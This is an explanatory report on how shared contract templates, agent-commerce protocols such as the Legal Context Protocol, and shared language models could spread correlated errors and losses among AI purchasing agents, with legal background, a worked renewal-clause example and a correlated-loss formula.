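# How shared contract templates could spread errors among AI agents

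## What a shared template is and how one error could reach many agents

A contract template is a set of terms that someone writes once and many parties use in separate transactions. It can be a contract text or a form that software can process. Familiar examples are the standard terms of an airline, a phone company or an online shop. AI agents, programs that plan and act for someone else, have started to use templates too. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes agents that can buy services, commit money and accept terms with no human review.

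If thousands of agents rely on the same text, or interpret it with the same model, a single mistake can cost thousands of buyers money at about the same time. Nobody appears to have documented such a failure among AI agents, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from theory, experiments on language models and studies of how people copy contracts. The rest comes from faults that reached many parties at once in contract markets, blockchain contracts, automated trading and ordinary software.

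### The basic terms

A clause is a single provision of a contract, such as the one on price, delivery or cancellation. A default term applies unless a party changes it. For example, a platform might set delivery at ten days unless the buyer asks for something else.

The AI agents discussed here are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to interpret and produce language. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such agents as a language model joined to other software, such as tools, communication protocols and a memory. Because the model is only one part of an agent, a hundred companies can each sell a purchasing agent under their own brand while all hundred products run on the same model.

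The principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that is bound by the agreements the agent makes. Lawyers use "principal" and "agent" more narrowly. In US agency law, an agent is a person who has consented to act for another person, under that person's control and with a duty of loyalty. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of that law. DeMott classes an AI agent as a tool because software is not a person. Mik concludes that the tool's user is liable for what it does, and that agency law isn't needed to reach that result. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a proposal, not yet law, for a new type of corporate entity for AI agents.

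### How software can bind its principal

A buyer can owe money under terms that no person has read. US law addressed this well before language models existed, in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. In one of its examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts within preset limits and a supplier's computer confirms the order. The drafters also foresaw software that could learn from experience, and left courts room to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

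UETA is a model statute, so it has force only where a legislature enacts it. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer, reports that every state except New York has enacted it, as has the District of Columbia. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* uses the same words as the 1999 model text for the rule on contracts between electronic agents.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote a similar text for the rest of the world, the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 5, a contract does not lose its validity merely because no human reviewed or intervened in its formation. Article 7 attributes each action of an automated system to a person. Any procedure the parties have agreed on determines who that person is, and according to the guide,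 this includes platform rules that both sides have accepted. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. A platform's rules can therefore determine, for all its users at once, to whom an action by software is attributed.

UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of enactments, dated 1 September, has no column for the Model Law, so it is unclear how many countries have enacted it.

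Neither text settles what a contract means. Under UETA, the ordinary law that governs a contract determines its terms, and an unclear clause stays unclear whether people or programs agreed to it.

### An invented example: the renewal clause

A hypothetical platform sells printed cartons to small businesses. Under its default supply terms, each order renews once, at the same price, "unless cancelled within 30 days". The drafter forgot to say when the 30 days start.

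The terms take effect on 1 March. Every day from then on, purchasing agents for 200 different businesses each place one $500 order. The businesses have all given their agents much the same instructions: try the cartons, keep the option of a second batch open for as long as possible, then cancel.

One order, placed on 1 March, goes as follows:

1. The agent retrieves the terms, finds nothing in them that its instructions forbid, and accepts.
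2. The cartons arrive on 10 March. The agent counts 30 days from delivery and schedules the cancellation for 9 April.
3. The platform's billing program counts from the order, so for the platform the period ends on 31 March.
4. On 1 April the billing program renews the order and charges the buyer another $500.
5. On 9 April the agent sends its cancellation, and the platform rejects it as late.

The next day's orders go the same way one day later, and so on through the month.

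A court might also count from the moment the buyer received the platform's confirmation. Under the default term in section 15 of UETA, which applies unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an electronic message is received once it enters the system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form that the system can process, even if no individual knows it is there. This establishes when the buyer received the confirmation, but not whether receipt starts the 30 days. A perfect record of the transaction, of the kind that some of the new standards for agent commerce provide, would not resolve the dispute either, because both sides agree on the words and differ only on their meaning.

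### Three sources of error

The example so far involves a drafting flaw, an error in a template's text that appears in every transaction using that template. Because the buyers share this text, each has accepted a clause with a gap in it, whatever software they use.

If the text were corrected so that the period runs for 30 days "from the order date", the agents might still count from delivery, perhaps because most of the contracts in their model's training data work that way. The buyers would each lose the same $500, but because of a fault in the model rather than the clause. This is a shared misreading, in which many agents interpret a sound clause in the same wrong way. ("Misreading" is shorthand here for processing a text and acting on a wrong result.) A buyer whose agent runs on another model may well cancel in time.

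Reinterpretation can affect many contracts without any agent making a mistake. Suppose the template has its original wording, and for two years the platform and the agents have all counted the period from delivery without trouble. Then a court, in a dispute between two other companies, rules that such a period runs from the order. The ruling affects every contract with that clause and the same governing law, including contracts that agents accepted long before. An outside event can have a similar effect without changing the clause's meaning. If a dock strike delays deliveries by six weeks, a period that runs from the order will end before any buyer has seen the goods.

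| Source of error | Shared component | Who is exposed | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting flaw | The text | Everyone who uses the template, whatever their software | New wording, though existing contracts keep the old words unless the parties amend them |
| Shared misreading | The model | Everyone whose agent runs on that model, on any platform with a similar clause | A corrected model, or a separate check on its output |
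| Reinterpretation | The law, or the circumstances in which the clause operates | Every contract that contains the clause and falls under the ruling or event | New wording for later deals; amendment or legislation for earlier ones |

Real cases would probably mix these. An unclear clause makes it easier for agents to misread the contract, and a common model can lead them all to misread it the same way. If the buyers' agents ran on ten unrelated models, some might count from the order and others from delivery, and only part of the group would pay for unwanted cartons. The platform's billing program could also run on the same model as the buyers' agents. Both sides would then make the same error, no one would complain, and the error would go unnoticed until an auditor or a judge looked at the clause.

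### Common cause, contagion and systemic failure

The buyers in the example all lose money because they depend on the same faulty thing. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single shared fault causes many failures at once and none of them causes the others. In contagion, trouble spreads from one party to the next through debts, prices or dependence. For example, a business that is short of cash after the second charge might pay its supplier late, and the supplier might then miss a loan payment. If the parties had no dealings with one another, the common-cause failure would still happen because the renewal charges would still arrive, but there would be no contagion because the late payments would not spread.

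Reid and colleagues draw much the same line. They use "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents on similar models fail on the same inputs. (A monoculture is a population whose members all rely on the same component.) They use "cascading reliability failures" for errors that pass from agent to agent and grow on the way. Their analysis deliberately excludes open markets and covers only agents inside one organisation that controls how they are all set up. Their terms are useful for describing purchases between strangers, but their analysis doesn't measure how often such failures would happen there.

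Contagion between firms and a faulty clause they all share require different remedies. Limits on credit between firms can slow contagion, but they do nothing about a faulty clause that all the firms have accepted. Using a greater variety of texts or models helps with that problem. A shared fault can also set off contagion, since it may weaken thousands of firms in the same week and leave them less able to absorb another firm's late payment.

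Losses become a systemic failure when they are so large or so simultaneous that a market or service stops working for parties who made no mistake. No fixed number of losses makes a failure systemic. If six thousand businesses each receive an extra $500 of cartons, they and the platform are harmed, but cartons are still on sale. The failure could become systemic if the unwanted renewals used up the stock and a food producer on quite different terms could not pack its goods. It could also become systemic if so many buyers disputed their charges on one day that the payment company suspended the whole platform.

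### What decides how severe the error is

The harm from an error in a shared component depends mostly on how many parties use it, how fast the agents act, how soon someone notices, and whether anyone can undo the result.

The number of parties using a template limits how much harm a flaw in it can do. A flaw in terms that cover one sale in fifty cannot do as much harm as the same flaw in terms that cover half the market. The theory of correlated loss has a formula for this relation.

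The losses from a bad clause depend on how fast agents place orders and how soon someone notices the error. The carton example shows this, assuming that every buyer meant to cancel. If someone spots the problem when the first charges appear on 1 April, 200 orders have renewed, at a cost of $100,000, and all the later buyers can still cancel in time. If no one notices until 9 April, when the platform rejects the first late cancellations, 1,800 orders have renewed, at a cost of $900,000. If the buyers find out from their statements on 30 April, the total is 6,000 orders and $3 million. With 2,000 orders a day instead of 200, each figure would be ten times as large, with no more time to react. A long gap between accepting a clause and seeing its effect is therefore dangerous in itself, because agents can keep accepting the clause throughout the gap.

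Whether a buyer can undo the renewal depends partly on the law, which some commentators read differently from the drafters of UETA. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also give prompt notice, follow the rules on returning anything received, and not have benefited from it. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, treat this as a right to reverse a purchasing agent's own mistakes, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also applies it to purchases that such agents make. The official comment by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws limits the right to errors by human individuals. It leaves an electronic agent's error to any security procedure the parties agreed on, or else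 to the general law of mistake. The comment seems the safer guide because it follows the section's wording.

The law of mistake is harder to use. According to Stern and Greenwood, the buyer must have been wrong about a basic assumption of the contract, the mistake must have had a material and harmful effect, and the buyer must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Six thousand buyers might each have to prove all of this in a dispute over $500.

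UNCITRAL explains in its guide that the UN text starts from the principle that a party bears the risk of its own system's output. Optional article 8 limits this principle when the user could not reasonably have expected the system's action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Under this wording, the earliest buyers have the least protection, because the platform has not yet received complaints and has little reason to suspect a problem.

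A platform can do far more than a court to undo this kind of error. The guide mentions trading platforms whose rules reverse erroneous transactions. A carton seller with a similar rule could refund all 6,000 charges in an afternoon, though it would still have several thousand batches of cartons with other companies' names on them.

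## Who writes the terms that AI agents accept today

Sellers, and the platforms they sell through, write most of the terms that AI agents accept. Since 2025, technology companies, payment firms and an arbitration body have published several standards for purchases by agents. Most cover how an agent finds a seller, pays, or proves it had permission to buy, but do not set the wording of the contract. The exception is a privacy standard under which an agent picks from a list of ready-made agreements.

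### How terms reach an agent

The fullest public description of the process comes from the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), an open standard that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that serves the legal industry, released on 24 June 2026. In the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, a company's purchasing agent signs up for an online service with a minimum spend of $25,000 a year:

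1. The seller publishes its terms as a file on its website, along with a smaller file that points to them.
2. The agent looks for the smaller file, which has the same location on every seller's site.
3. The agent downloads the terms and checks that they are the version the seller advertised.
4. The company lets its agent sign alone only for commitments below $10,000, so an employee reads the terms and approves them. The agent then signs.
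5. The seller checks the signature, confirms the enrolment and sends a receipt. The charges follow.
6. Both sides keep the terms, the signature and the receipt.

Small purchases involve little of this. When the same agent buys a single use of the service for less than $10, it retrieves the terms, checks which country's law applies, pays, and keeps a copy. Nobody signs anything, because going ahead with the purchase counts as consent, according to the Legal Context Protocol's *Examples*. The carton platform's renewal clause would pass a check like this because its gap doesn't involve price, file format or jurisdiction.

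PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, but the American Arbitration Association describes it as an audit trail that doesn't slow or block a deal. The worked example supports the association's description, because the pause there comes from the buyer's own spending policy and doesn't happen if the buyer sets no limit.

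### What the Legal Context Protocol fixes

According to the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the smaller file, legal-context.json, has one required field, "terms", which holds the address of the terms document. The document can be in any format, but it must be a complete file that anyone can download, not a section of a web page. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, found the same single required field in the version that the two organisations released in June.

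An agent may store and reuse legal-context.json but should fetch a new copy within 24 hours. Reusing the file can delay a correction. If the carton platform publishes corrected terms at a new address and leaves the old file online, an agent that fetched legal-context.json an hour earlier could keep using the old terms for another 23 hours. At 200 orders a day, the correction could miss most of a day's orders.

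An optional field containing a hash of the terms reduces this problem. A hash is a long number computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The agent computes the hash of the text it downloaded and compares it with the one in the seller's latest offer. If they differ, according to Four Pillars, the agent should stop. Buyers can't make this check if the seller leaves out the hash. Long sessions complicate matters further. For x402, a protocol for payments over the web, Legal Context Protocol guidance recommends attaching the terms when a session opens, and those terms then govern every payment in the session.

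The hash proves which text applied, but it doesn't show whether that text contains errors. The Legal Context Protocol's *Reference Implementation* notes that one document can govern millions of transactions, all with the same hash. If an error came to light, this would at least make the affected purchases easy to find. The American Arbitration Association's May 2026 podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* includes an invented case in which a manufacturer's agent, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the manufacturer cover its suppliers' legal claims. The agent does so in 12,000 transactions over one weekend. Good records would show the manufacturer exactly what it had accepted, but they would not have prevented the agent from accepting it.

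Comparing hashes of whole documents also can't show that different sellers share a clause. If a hundred shops copy the same faulty renewal clause and each adds its own name and address, their documents will have a hundred different hashes.

### Whether published clauses encourage copying

The AAA says that the protocol "does not standardize terms or advise parties on them". That is true of the required part, which would work equally well if every seller's terms were unique, but not of the optional fields for disputes. One of these, the clause identifier, holds a hash of the dispute clause alone, and another gives the address of the clause's text. A third points to a dispute resolution provider's catalogue. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* explains that agents can browse such a catalogue and generate a customised clause from it.

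*The Standard* describes the identifier as a way to verify that a clause matches a known published one. If a seller copies a published clause exactly, buyers can recognise its identifier, but changing even one word to improve the clause produces an unfamiliar identifier. This gives sellers a reason to copy clauses exactly, including any mistakes. Buyers' policies could also discourage sellers from writing their own terms. Under the most demanding policy in the worked example, the buyer accepts only three sets of arbitration rules, from the AAA, the International Chamber of Commerce and the arbitration company JAMS, so a seller with its own dispute procedure would lose the sale.

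The effect may be weaker for several reasons. The fields are optional, and the buyer's policy in the example checks the name of the arbitration rules, so two sellers with differently worded clauses could both pass. A catalogue with enough choices might produce more variety than sellers would create on their own. A fault in a dispute clause also does no harm until something else goes wrong. It would matter most if another shared error led thousands of buyers to try to use the clause in the same month.

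The AAA helps to run the Legal Context Protocol and also sells arbitration. The sample file in the protocol's *Schema*, an early draft, names the AAA's rules and points to its clause and catalogue. Integra's own implementation sends disputes to the AAA. Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed* reports on a proposed class action that accuses the AAA of monopolising consumer arbitration. The AAA has asked the court to dismiss the case. No court has found a monopoly, and the suit concerns the arbitration market in general, not agents.

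The protocol could also grow. In the podcast, Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, said that contributors would have to agree which terms agents must be able to find. She also invited lawyers to consider building legal principles, "procedural or substantive", into later standards, which would go well beyond showing agents where terms are. Widespread reuse of dispute clauses through the protocol is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it.

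### MyTerms: uniformity by design

The engineering association IEEE (2026) reversed the usual roles for privacy terms in its standard 7012-2025, or MyTerms. The individual proposes the terms, and the website or other service accepts them. The terms must come from a roster of standard agreements kept by an independent, non-business body. The individual's software points to one or more of these agreements, and the service accepts one. The standard doesn't cover negotiation over the wording.

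*MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026) proposes a technical procedure for negotiating contract terms. It is one person's draft, not an adopted standard, but its example has only five agreements, which suggests how short a list of standard agreements might be. The strictest allows a service to use personal data only to deliver what the person asked for. The other four add analytics, tracking, profiling and sharing with third parties, one at a time. An unclear definition of "service delivery" would therefore affect users of all five.

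Agents also share the procedure for matching the two sides. In one of Curtis's examples, a person has approved both the strictest agreement and the one that allows analytics. The service requires the strictest agreement and also supports the other, and the agents sign the one that allows analytics. Someone who approved both to be flexible might not expect that result, and everyone with those settings would get it.

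A central roster makes errors easier to find and correct. More people can examine each text when there are five than when there are five million, and the body that keeps the roster can replace a bad text for all future users in a single step. Curtis's draft requires old versions to remain available but removes them from the list on offer.

Some lawyers want something similar for purchases. Stern and Greenwood imagine a library of pre-approved terms that both people and AI agents can understand, and they compare it to the Creative Commons copyright licences. They expect it to help the parties understand their terms in the same way. But if the same few models interpreted every clause, both parties could also make the same mistake about what a term means.

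### What the checkout and payment standards leave to merchants

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* credits the protocol of the same name (ACP) to Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. Under ACP, a seller provides five operations that let an agent create, change and complete a checkout. ACP's *Getting started for Sellers* leaves prices, discounts, taxes, stock and delivery to the seller. The payment company Adyen documents a field in ACP's responses for links to the seller's policies. The agent receives a link, so it has to retrieve and interpret the policy text itself.

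ACP provides links that an agent can follow to find terms, and the Legal Context Protocol's (LCP) own integration guide mentions entries for terms of use, privacy and returns. These links are less reliable than a hashed document. LCP's *Appendix B*, which compares ten other protocols with LCP, understates what ACP offers by listing it as having no way to discover terms.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) comes from Google, Shopify and several retailers. UCP's *Schema Reference* requires links to documents such as the terms of service and privacy policy. Merchants can also send return and refund terms as structured data that software can process directly. If they don't, the agent has to rely on the linked documents. Structured data makes a model less likely to misread a policy, but someone has to convert the policy into data, which can introduce errors. A platform that did this for all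 its merchants could make the same mistake in every conversion.

UCP also contains a default that affects sales directly. A checkout expires six hours after it is created unless the merchant sets an expiry time. This is harmless for most goods, but merchants whose costs change by the hour could all lose money by leaving the field empty.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers an agent's authority to pay. Google started it, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for online authentication, now runs it. Digital Applied (2026) describes three signed statements, one each for what the buyer wants, what is in the cart and what the buyer will pay. These statements can prove that an agent stayed within its instructions, but they would not settle the carton dispute because they don't supply the terms of the sale.

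The newest of these standards is the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", which Meta and the software company Sierra announced in October 2026. It lets a person's agent find a company, sign in and act on an account. According to the protocol's official site, each company decides what agents can do there, and the user decides whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes how a company can propose an important action and the person then approves that exact version. This guards against changes between approval and purchase, but not against a bad clause already in the version the person approved.

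| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Context Protocol | Where terms are and how to verify them | The terms |
| MyTerms | The wording of privacy agreements | Which agreement on the roster applies |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The steps of a checkout | Prices, delivery and the merchant's policies |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Checkout data, mandatory links, a six-hour default expiry | The text behind the links |
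| Agent Payments Protocol | Proof of what the buyer authorised | The terms of the sale |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Discovery, sign-in and a basic choice of permissions | What each company allows agents to do |

### The agreements behind the standards

A merchant that writes its own terms of sale still depends on contracts it did not write. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes a merchant that sells through Shopify, takes payments through Stripe, uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and reaches customers through apps that Apple or Google control. These companies usually post their standard agreements without negotiation and reserve the right to change them, sometimes immediately and sometimes after 14 or 30 days.

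These platform agreements are probably the most widely shared texts in agent commerce. They are unusual among templates because the platform has the right to change them after they are accepted. It can therefore introduce a flaw into all its existing contracts in one day, and can remove the flaw just as quickly.

FBT Gibbons's examples of how sudden such changes can be include Twitter's and Reddit's new rules for access by outside software in 2023. Both companies made these changes deliberately, not through drafting errors, and other businesses still lost access they had built on. In the European Union, platforms must generally give businesses at least 15 days' notice of a change, and a change without the required notice is void. The United States has no general equivalent, so American merchants may have less time to spot a bad clause before it applies.

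The layers can also conflict. A customer's contract with the company behind an agent might authorise automatic purchases while the merchant's terms allow only purchases that a human starts. If the merchant's clause came from a shared template, every merchant using that template would have the same conflict, even though each document makes sense on its own.

### How much agents actually buy

Nobody appears to publish the total number or value of purchases that AI agents make. The best-documented attempt at selling through a chatbot was small and short-lived. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the United States in September 2025, with Etsy and Shopify as partners, to let ChatGPT users buy things without leaving the chat. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Shopify's president said on 3 March 2026 that about a dozen Shopify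 merchants were selling through AI tools.

Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the removal of Instant Checkout to the next day. OpenAI confirmed the change on 24 March. Its *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the first version had not been flexible enough, and that merchants could use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. Even before the change, the buyer confirmed the shipping details and paid, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). Instant Checkout is therefore poor evidence about agents that accept terms without a person present.

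Other services let software finish the purchase. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce where we are now* describes Amazon's Buy For Me, an agent that completes orders on other merchants' websites using the address and card from the customer's Amazon account. Amazon has tested it since April 2025. Demand seems limited so far. In a March 2026 Forrester survey, regular users of AI answer engines in the United States, Britain and Canada said they used them least for completing purchases. PYMNTS reports that 23% of American consumers trust AI to handle payments.

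Purchases between businesses may be a better fit for agents. The usual evidence is a forecast by the research firm Gartner, quoted by the AAA, that by 2028 AI agents will be intermediaries in 90% of business-to-business purchases, worth more than $15 trillion. That could include purchases in which an agent only compares suppliers and a manager signs the contract. The forecast also doesn't show how many of the purchases would use the same terms or the same model. This matters because a much smaller sum under one contract would carry more risk of a common failure than $15 trillion spread over a million unrelated contracts.

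Low volumes limit the damage that a shared error could do today, but that could change by next year because a large platform can connect all its merchants at once. OpenAI says that products from Shopify merchants already appear in ChatGPT through Shopify's catalogue, with no work by the merchants.

### Whether many standards mean many texts

The number of standards is a poor guide to how much the terms vary. Many standards do different jobs and can work together in one purchase. Digital Applied describes a purchase in which an agent uses one protocol to search a catalogue, UCP to build the cart and AP2 to prove that the buyer authorised the payment. Even when two standards compete, a shop that supports both will probably link to the same terms from each, so a flaw in those terms would reach buyers through either standard.

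The standards also share backers. Stripe helped create ACP. It also endorsed UCP at its launch, according to TSG's *Google Takes Agentic Retail into Chat*. *The Agentic Commerce Frontier* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Stripe joined the council that steers UCP, along with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026) lists Stripe, Shopify and Walmart among the companies developing Poppy. A merchant can therefore support several standards and still depend on one payment company for all of them, although shared backers do not prove that the standards share contract terms.

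Real variety would have to come from the texts and the models that agents use. Merchants' own terms probably differ a good deal, at least on the surface, because none of the checkout standards supplies them, but how much wording they share is unknown. Little is known about the models either. LCP's comparison of protocols covers agent identity but doesn't list the model an agent runs on. Different models can also work from the same text. The Chancery Lane Project offers its library of reviewed clauses to users of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The library helps people draft contracts and does not make deals for agents, but an error in one of its clauses would be available through all four.

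Neely's opinion, written three days after Poppy's announcement, is that most customers will accept whatever permissions an agent recommends, so that "the default effectively becomes the standard". A small check the following month shows how a platform can make the same choice for many merchants. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, relays Sierra's statement that every Shopify store now publishes a Poppy file automatically. It also reports that on 17 November the files of three Shopify stores were all still in version 0.4, which is incompatible with version 1.0. Three stores are a tiny sample, and the post mentions no losses. But an agent that supported only version 1.0 would have failed at all three because of the format of a file that the shopkeepers had not written.

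## What theory says about uniformity and correlated loss

When agents share a template, drafting flaws hit the same number of them on average, but the losses come together. A market with many templates has a few losses all the time, while a market with a single template usually has none and, on rare occasions, thousands at once.

### The loss formula

Suppose that N agents each use one template, and that template i has a share sᵢ of them. The concentration index, H, is the sum of the squared shares:

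H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If every agent uses the same template, H is 1. If the agents split evenly among ten templates, H is 0.1, and if each agent has its own, H is 1/N. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl index, to measure how much a few companies dominate an industry.

Each template has a probability p of containing a flaw, independently of the others, and a flaw hits everyone who uses that template. The formula follows in four steps:

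1. A flaw in template i hits N × sᵢ agents. It occurs with probability p, so template i hits N × sᵢ × p agents on average.
2. The shares add up to 1, so all the templates together hit Np agents on average, whatever H is.
3. Variance measures how widely outcomes scatter around their average. For a single event with probability p, it is p(1 − p). A flaw in template i hits N × sᵢ agents at once, so its variance is N²sᵢ²p(1 − p).
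4. The variances of independent events add up, which gives N²p(1 − p)H in total. The standard deviation is the square root of this, or N√(p(1 − p)H).

For 10,000 agents, the results are:

| Templates in use | Chance of a flaw in each | H | Average number hit | Standard deviation | Chance that more than half are hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each agent | 1% | 0.0001 | 100 | 10 | Negligible |
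| Ten, equally popular | 1% | 0.1 | 100 | 315 | About 1 in 5 billion |
| One | 1% | 1 | 100 | 995 | 1 in 100 |
| One, after careful review | 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 316 | 1 in 1,000 |

With a separate template for each agent, between 70 and 130 agents lose money almost every time. With ten templates, no agent loses money nine times out of ten, and in most of the remaining cases a single flawed template causes losses for 1,000 agents. More than half the agents lose money only if at least six of the ten templates are flawed. With one template, either every agent loses money or none does.

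The number of templates on offer can be misleading. If one template has half the market and fifty others have 1% each, H is 0.255, about the same as for four equally popular templates. There is still a 1 in 100 chance that a flaw hits at least half the agents. H also depends on what counts as a template. If a hundred shops copy one renewal clause into otherwise different documents, H for that clause is 1.

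A clean record is weak evidence that a shared template is safe. If each version of a platform's terms has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, there is still about a 90% chance that ten versions in a row will have none.

### What careful review changes

A widely used template justifies more spending on lawyers than one used by a single shop. If careful review cuts the chance of a flaw in the single template from 1% to 0.1%, the average number of agents affected falls from 100 to 10. The standard deviation falls to 316, almost the same as for ten unreviewed templates. The two almost match because, when p is small, the standard deviation depends on p multiplied by H, so a tenfold cut in p offsets a tenfold rise in H.

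The largest possible loss is no smaller, however, and whether that matters depends on what happens when many agents fail together. If the only harm is that each affected buyer loses $500, the reviewed template is clearly better, with an average total loss of $5,000 against $50,000 for the ten unreviewed ones. But if the platform can afford to refund only 2,000 buyers, the reviewed template leaves an average of 8 buyers without a refund, because there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that 8,000 go unpaid. The ten unreviewed templates leave an average of only about 0.12, because at least three of them must be flawed before any buyer goes unpaid.

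If the platform publishes a new version of a single template every month, and each version has a 0.1% chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one market-wide flaw in ten years is about 11%. With ten carefully reviewed templates, flaws would still affect 10 agents on average, but a flaw that affected most of the market would be almost impossible. However, small failures would be about ten times as common as large ones are with a single template, and the lawyers would have ten texts to check.

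### Models count too

The same formula applies to shared misreadings if the shares are those of the models and p is the chance that a model misreads a given kind of clause.

Suppose that 10,000 agents use different templates, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, but all run on the same model. The model has a 1% chance of misreading renewal clauses, however they are worded. There is then a 1% chance that all 10,000 agents lose money, and the standard deviation of the number that lose money is 985, compared with 10 if the model made no mistakes. Using different templates doesn't protect against the model's error because every agent reads its template with the same model. Varied wording would help only if the model misread a particular phrase that some templates did not contain.

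Using several models helps to the extent that their errors are independent. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two models, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, H in the formula becomes H + ρ(1 − H). With ten equally popular models and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 738, compared with 315 if their errors were unrelated. Even if each of the 10,000 agents had its own model, a correlation of 0.1 would make the standard deviation as large as for ten unrelated models. The real correlation has to be measured by experiment. The same adjustment applies to templates whose authors copied from one another or used the same model to draft them.

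### Why users may choose too much uniformity

An agent's own chance of being hit is p, whether it shares its template with no other agents or with 9,999. People choosing a template therefore have little reason to care about H and several reasons to pick the one everyone else uses.

*Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) divides these reasons into learning benefits and network benefits. Learning benefits come from a common term's past use. Copying the term saves drafting time and avoids wording errors, courts may already have ruled on its meaning, and investors know it well enough to price it. Network benefits come from other companies' future use of the term, which keeps lawyers familiar with it and courts interpreting it. A company that writes its own clause gets a closer fit but loses many of these benefits.

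Part of the benefit of adopting a standard term goes to other users, so the market can settle on the wrong terms. According to Kahan and Klausner, a term may stay standard after it becomes outdated, it may be poor from the start, or it may suit most companies but spread to others that need something different. They add that the market can produce too little standardisation.

Lawyers can make the problem worse. Clients mostly judge a contract by how it turns out, and standard terms have more predictable results, so a cautious lawyer may prefer them even if a custom clause would serve the client better on average. The developer of a purchasing agent may feel the same pressure, because a loss that also hit every competitor's customers is easier to explain than one that hit only its own.

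A year later, Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, tested these ideas on event-risk covenants. These clauses, common in bonds of the late 1980s, protect lenders if something like a takeover makes the borrower much riskier. They found moderate to strong support for learning or network benefits and for costs of switching between terms. The underwriters, the banks that brought the bonds to market, also significantly influenced which terms companies chose. A platform that recommends terms to its merchants could have a similar influence.

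These benefits may be weaker for AI agents. A language model can draft a custom clause in seconds, so copying saves less time than it did in the 1990s. Disputes over $500 of cartons will also rarely produce the court rulings that make a bond clause valuable. But a model probably makes fewer mistakes with wording that appeared often in its training data, which would be a new kind of learning benefit.

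### When a more accurate shared tool gives worse results

Uniformity can do harm even when nothing malfunctions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

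Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it, whatever the other firm does, and yet leave both firms worse off than if neither had used it. They need two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either must still be better on average than the runner-up in the same ranking. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking was less accurate. The proof then goes as follows:

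1. Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as an evaluator and the rival uses the algorithm. A firm does better with its own evaluator, because a fresh opinion adds information about the candidates who are left.
2. Raise the algorithm's accuracy until the firm no longer prefers either method. It now does equally well with its evaluator or the algorithm, as long as the rival uses the algorithm.
3. If the rival switches to an evaluator, the firm with an evaluator does better still, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.
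4. Two firms with evaluators therefore do better than two firms with the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, and both are still worse off.

Purchasing agents could be in this position when they compete for limited stock. If one model ranks the suppliers for everyone, late buyers must choose from whatever is left on the same list. Interpreting a clause is different, because one agent's correct interpretation doesn't leave another agent worse off. A more accurate shared model would mean fewer misreadings on average, but because the agents share it, the remaining errors could all occur together.

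*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) gives a limit on the damage in hiring, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. When each firm chooses the ranking that is best for itself, the people hired are worth on average at least half as much as under the best possible combination of choices. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.)

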